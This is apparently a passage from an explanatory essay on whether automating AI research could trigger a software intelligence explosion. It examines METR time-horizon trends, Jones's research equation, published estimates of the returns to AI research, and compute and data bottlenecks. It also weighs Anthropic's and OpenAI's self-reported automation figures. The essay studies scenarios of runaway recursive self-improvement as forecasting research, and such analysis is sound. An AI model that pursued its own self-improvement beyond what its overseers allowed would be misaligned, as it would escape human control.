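The record is too short to identify a mild acceleration towards a singularity. The horizon has doubled about 15 times, from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 16 hours. Detecting an exponent of 1.1 would take about 19 doublings, even under ideal conditions, according to Li and colleagues' formula.

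METR's tasks also stop at the length where the curves would begin to diverge. The longest take people about 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable. When it evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could conclude only that the model had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours, a doubling time of four months would put the best systems at about 54 hours by October 2026, and a doubling time of 89 days would put them at about 84. The current tasks are too short to distinguish between these growth rates. METR described its June 2026 figures as not robust.

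Ord objected that the horizon can become infinite merely because reliability reaches 100 per cent, and longer tasks would not remove this difficulty. Suppose a system makes mistakes at a constant rate of h per hour of human work, and a single mistake ruins a task. It then completes a task of t hours with probability exp(−ht), so its 50 per cent horizon is 0.69/h hours. The next table follows such a system as its error rate falls by the same amount every six months.

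| Months | Mistakes per 100 hours | Success on one-hour tasks | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90.5% | 6.9 hours |
| 6 | 8 | 92.3% | 8.7 hours |
| 12 | 6 | 94.2% | 11.6 hours |
| 18 | 4 | 96.1% | 17.3 hours |
| 24 | 2 | 98.0% | 34.7 hours |
| 30 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The horizon follows a hyperbola, with a singularity at month 30, while the success rate on one-hour tasks rises almost linearly. If the error rate halved every six months instead, the horizon would double every six months and never become infinite. A hyperbola in METR's data could therefore simply mean that developers were on course to eliminate mistakes on one kind of task.

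A system with an infinite horizon could still lack skills that the tasks don't test. Ord mentions creativity, learning on the job and learning from few examples. The system might also need far more computing than another system to do the same work. Ord doubts that progress on this measure would shorten generation times enough for a singularity, because an infinite horizon only means that a system can complete tasks of any length. A system that never made a mistake could still take months to train its successor.

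## Measuring the feedback in AI research

Kurzweil doubted that the exponent in Moravec's power law was above 1 for knowledge, but neither man had an estimate of it for real research. Economists now try to estimate the exponent for AI by comparing how fast the software has improved with how much research that took.

### The research equation

Most of these studies start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

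dA/dt = kLᵃA^(1−b)

For AI, A is usually the efficiency of the software, or the amount of work an AI system does with a fixed amount of computing. L is the number of researchers and k is a constant. The exponent a, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If a is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent b, which is positive, describes how much harder ideas become to find. Without duplication, each doubling of A takes 2ᵇ times as much research as the one before.

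With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − b, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows. Jones attributed steady growth in technology to a growing number of researchers.

Ord shows what changes when AI does the research. If C is the amount of computing that runs AI researchers, then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice the work. Substituting this gives

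dA/dt = kCᵃA^(1+a−b)

With C fixed, this is Moravec's power law, and it has a singularity if a is greater than b.

Many economists report the ratio r = a/b instead of the exponent 1 + a − b. Both are above 1 exactly when a exceeds b. For example, if a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.6. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent instead.

The ratio is easier to measure. The percentage growth rate of A is kLᵃA^(−b), which stays constant only if Lᵃ grows as fast as Aᵇ. So during a period of steady progress,

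r = a/b = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of L)

If efficiency doubles every six months while the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 2. The ratio is also the exponent that relates the pace of AI-run research to the research already done. Let R be all the research done so far, after allowing for duplication. In Jones's equation, Aᵇ grows in proportion to R, apart from a starting constant. Once AI does the research, its pace, dR/dt, is therefore proportional to R^(a/b), or Rʳ.

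In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an example to show that progress speeds up only if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the last. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months if the pattern continued. In both cases ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last.

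A threshold of 1 means something different in some other models of feedback. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared AI with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. Because this factor was constant, the number of neutrons grew exponentially, doubling every two minutes. A constant r above 1 has a stronger effect because it makes the doubling times shrink. The speed of growth in the reactor also depended heavily on the length of each cycle. A small fraction of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and without that delay the neutron population would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same factor.

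### Estimates of the exponent

Ideas have become harder to find in ordinary industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors takes more and more research. In the best-known case, sustaining the doubling of chip density took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

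Even so, r is above 1 for chips. An 18-fold increase over about 43 years is growth of 7 per cent a year, while chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year under Moore's law, so r is about 5. The feedback has been weak because denser chips could not replace the engineers who designed them.

Tadepalli (2026) collects the published estimates of r for software in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used data on computer chess. Davidson and Houlden used computer vision (image recognition), and Ho and Whitfill used both vision and language models. Eth and Davidson compared how fast efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast research effort grew. They gave the most weight to language models and judged that their efficiency doubled about every six months. This was a compromise between eight months for the computing needed to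 train a model and four months for the cost of running one.

Tadepalli divided the growth rate of running efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 on a logarithmic scale, which gives a ratio of 1.07. The last two columns of the table show what each central estimate would imply if AI did all the research without duplicating effort and the first doubling of efficiency took a month.

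| Estimate | Data | Central r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer | never |
| Tadepalli | cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter | 23 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter | 9 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter | 7.5 months |
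| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter | 3.6 months |
| Forethought | several fields | none | 1–4 | up to 41% shorter | 2.5 months at r = 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range is entirely above it. The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff, but AI companies have also been increasing the computing they use for experiments. If computing made up half of research effort and tripled every year, his estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.94.

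Progress can be very fast whether r is above or below the threshold. Forethought considers an r of 0.7, at which each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling took one month, AI software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months.

These estimates treat software as a single feedback loop. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study several loops that feed one another. Suppose that software x and hardware y follow

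dx/dt = x^0.8 y^0.3 and dy/dt = y^0.8 x^0.3

If either quantity stayed constant, the other would grow more slowly than exponentially. But if they start equal, they stay equal, and each grows at a rate of x^1.1, which leads to a singularity. If the cross-exponent were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the combined exponent would be 0.9 and there would be no singularity. For larger systems, the combined exponent is the dominant eigenvalue of a table that lists how strongly each quantity affects the growth of every other.

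Separate estimates below 1 for software and hardware therefore don't rule out a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues add economic feedback loops, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They expect these loops to be slower than the software loop.

### Work that only humans can do

The equation L = CA treats quantity as a perfect substitute for quality. Tadepalli objects that, in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord notes that, because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but no increase in intelligence. He considers the result something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its own intelligence.

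Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only humans can do. AI's capability determines what share of the tasks it can do, and its efficiency determines how much work it does on them.

Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and has unlimited computing, so all the humans move to the remaining tenth. If extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another, research goes at most ten times as fast as it would with humans alone. At Tadepalli's baseline, where it partly can, the limit is about 370 times. Either limit holds until AI learns to do more of the tasks. But if AI does so without becoming more efficient, the same computers have to be divided among more tasks. In this model, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the rate of progress.

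To measure capability, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizon with the lengths of the 96 tasks it is based on. He estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from using more computing power in training, he found that capability had a return of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency had a lower return, 1.07, so it is the more likely obstacle.

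Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws, but he does not present this figure as the probability of an explosion. The result depended mainly on how fast efficiency improves. Both returns were above 1 in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

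The capability estimate is large but uncertain. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so they may not be a fair sample of the work at an AI company. Tadepalli also assumes that the same pattern holds for tasks much longer than those METR can measure. But the longest projects may be the hardest to automate, and they matter most for whether humans remain a bottleneck.

### Experiments and computing

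Researchers also need computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. If AI researchers multiply while this computing stays fixed, they may spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, research needs labour and computing in fixed proportions, while above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for leading AI companies. In their main model, labour and computing were strong substitutes, but when they allowed for the growing cost of experiments on the largest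 AI models, the elasticity was close to 0.

The next table shows how this could change the exponent in the research equation. It assumes that labour and computing contribute equally at the start, with a = 1 and b = 0.4. AI labour then grows while experimental computing stays fixed.

| AI labour (start = 1) | Exponent if elasticity of substitution is 0.5 | Exponent if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
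| 10 | 0.69 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 1.59 |

Both cases begin with the same acceleration. In the middle column, the acceleration ends when AI labour has grown by only half, and progress then slows. In the last column, the feedback keeps getting stronger and leads to a singularity. So an accurate measurement of the exponent today would not distinguish the two cases.

Forethought thinks that AI researchers could find ways around the shortage, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper. This argument holds only if methods that work in small experiments also work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been faster at large scale, at about 2.5-fold a year for leading models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

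In an extreme version of this dependence, capability equals training computing multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training computing. If training computing is fixed at 1,000, raising algorithmic quality from 100 to 1,000 increases capability tenfold, but further algorithmic progress does nothing until the company buys more computers.

Training data may run short too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists data, along with computing, as something that could slow software progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some data improvements, such as removing poor text from a training set, give a one-time gain. But AI systems may be able to produce some new data themselves, including problems for trial-and-error training.

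### The value of one point of capability

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of how research will work after full automation. They ask whether AI is already improving fast enough to sustain an acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index as their measure. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points gained per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

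The return to research is again r, which they set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. From past models, they estimate that tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points, as would tripling the computing used for training. With r at 1, the next tripling of efficiency requires three times the research effort. A 7-point rise in the index must therefore triple research effort, which means increasing it by about 15 per cent per point.

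To calculate the figure, they compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the coding agent Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that its newer models made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4.

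This is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also cite METR's survey of technical workers, who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table applies their formula to each estimate, keeping the growth of research inputs at threefold.

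| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining of leading models | 18% |
| 3-fold | pretraining; used in the calibration | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all software improvements | 13% |
| 10-fold | all software improvements | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. If research inputs have lately grown faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises.

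A second method in the paper suggests that the true gain is well below 9 per cent. If companies spend efficiently, the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers shows how much those researchers contribute at the margin. The gain per point is that share multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which measures the degree to which better models can replace additional computing. For a gain of 15 per cent, companies would have to spend 50 to 100 per cent of their research budget on running AI researchers, and for 9 per cent, about 30 to 60 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. But this check is also rough, because the range of 0.15 to 0.3 comes from older models.

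They expect the gain per point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which produced models of little use in research.

Their result doesn't contradict Tadepalli's. They estimate how strong the feedback is now, while humans still do much of the research, whereas his returns apply to the long run, as AI takes over more of it. The feedback could be too weak now but become strong enough later.

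### Past the threshold

If the gain passed 15 per cent per point, progress would be accelerating by itself at that moment. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as percentage growth that rises with the level of technology while outside inputs stay fixed. Something of size x that grows at a rate of x ln x meets this definition whenever x is above 1, but it never reaches infinity. Ord suggests that AI research could follow such a law if AI researchers benefited a little from one another's work, so that each one's productivity was proportional to the logarithm of their number. With x researchers, total progress would then be proportional to x ln x.

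Tadepalli's model has no such case because he assumes that elasticities stay constant. Under that assumption, any self-sustaining acceleration ends in a singularity.

The acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt in which AI improves only one part of the software. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's computing. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the computing needed for the same work falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even an infinite improvement in that process could only double overall efficiency. The researchers expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making a program run faster, and less in designing new kinds of models.

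Some forecasters assume the acceleration from the start. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, included a super-exponential version in its 2025 forecast of METR's time horizon, in which each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. This growth is hyperbolic, with an exponent of about 1.15. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

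Critics fairly objected that the data did not establish this hyperbolic shape, and that a hyperbola reaches every target by a fixed date. With a steady doubling time, a target a thousand times larger takes ten more doublings, or 45 more months. On the hyperbola, the extra time can't exceed the time left before the singularity.

### What AI companies report

AI companies have better data on their own research than anyone else, but they choose what to publish and usually take the measurements themselves. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Neither figure measures how much faster AI improved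 as a result. More code does not necessarily make a program better, and good decisions may still have to wait for experiments.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research is automated. According to Tadepalli, it divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. It used its own models as raters, and it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though humans still supervise that work.

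By Tadepalli's formula, this might change the overall pace only a little. Even if AI did that 26 per cent alone, with unlimited computing, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast if the tasks can't replace one another, and about 2.2 times as fast at his baseline. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite its July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the company finds AI labour increasingly worth paying for, but the figure measures research input rather than output. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

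In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that such results show a higher level of AI performance but no increase in the rate of improvement. If AI doubled the speed of research once and then helped no further, all of these companies' figures would improve, but progress would still be exponential, only faster.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company measure the feedback by giving its teams random amounts of AI labour and experimental computing, then comparing their progress. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either one, limited computing would probably hold back even a very large number of AI researchers.
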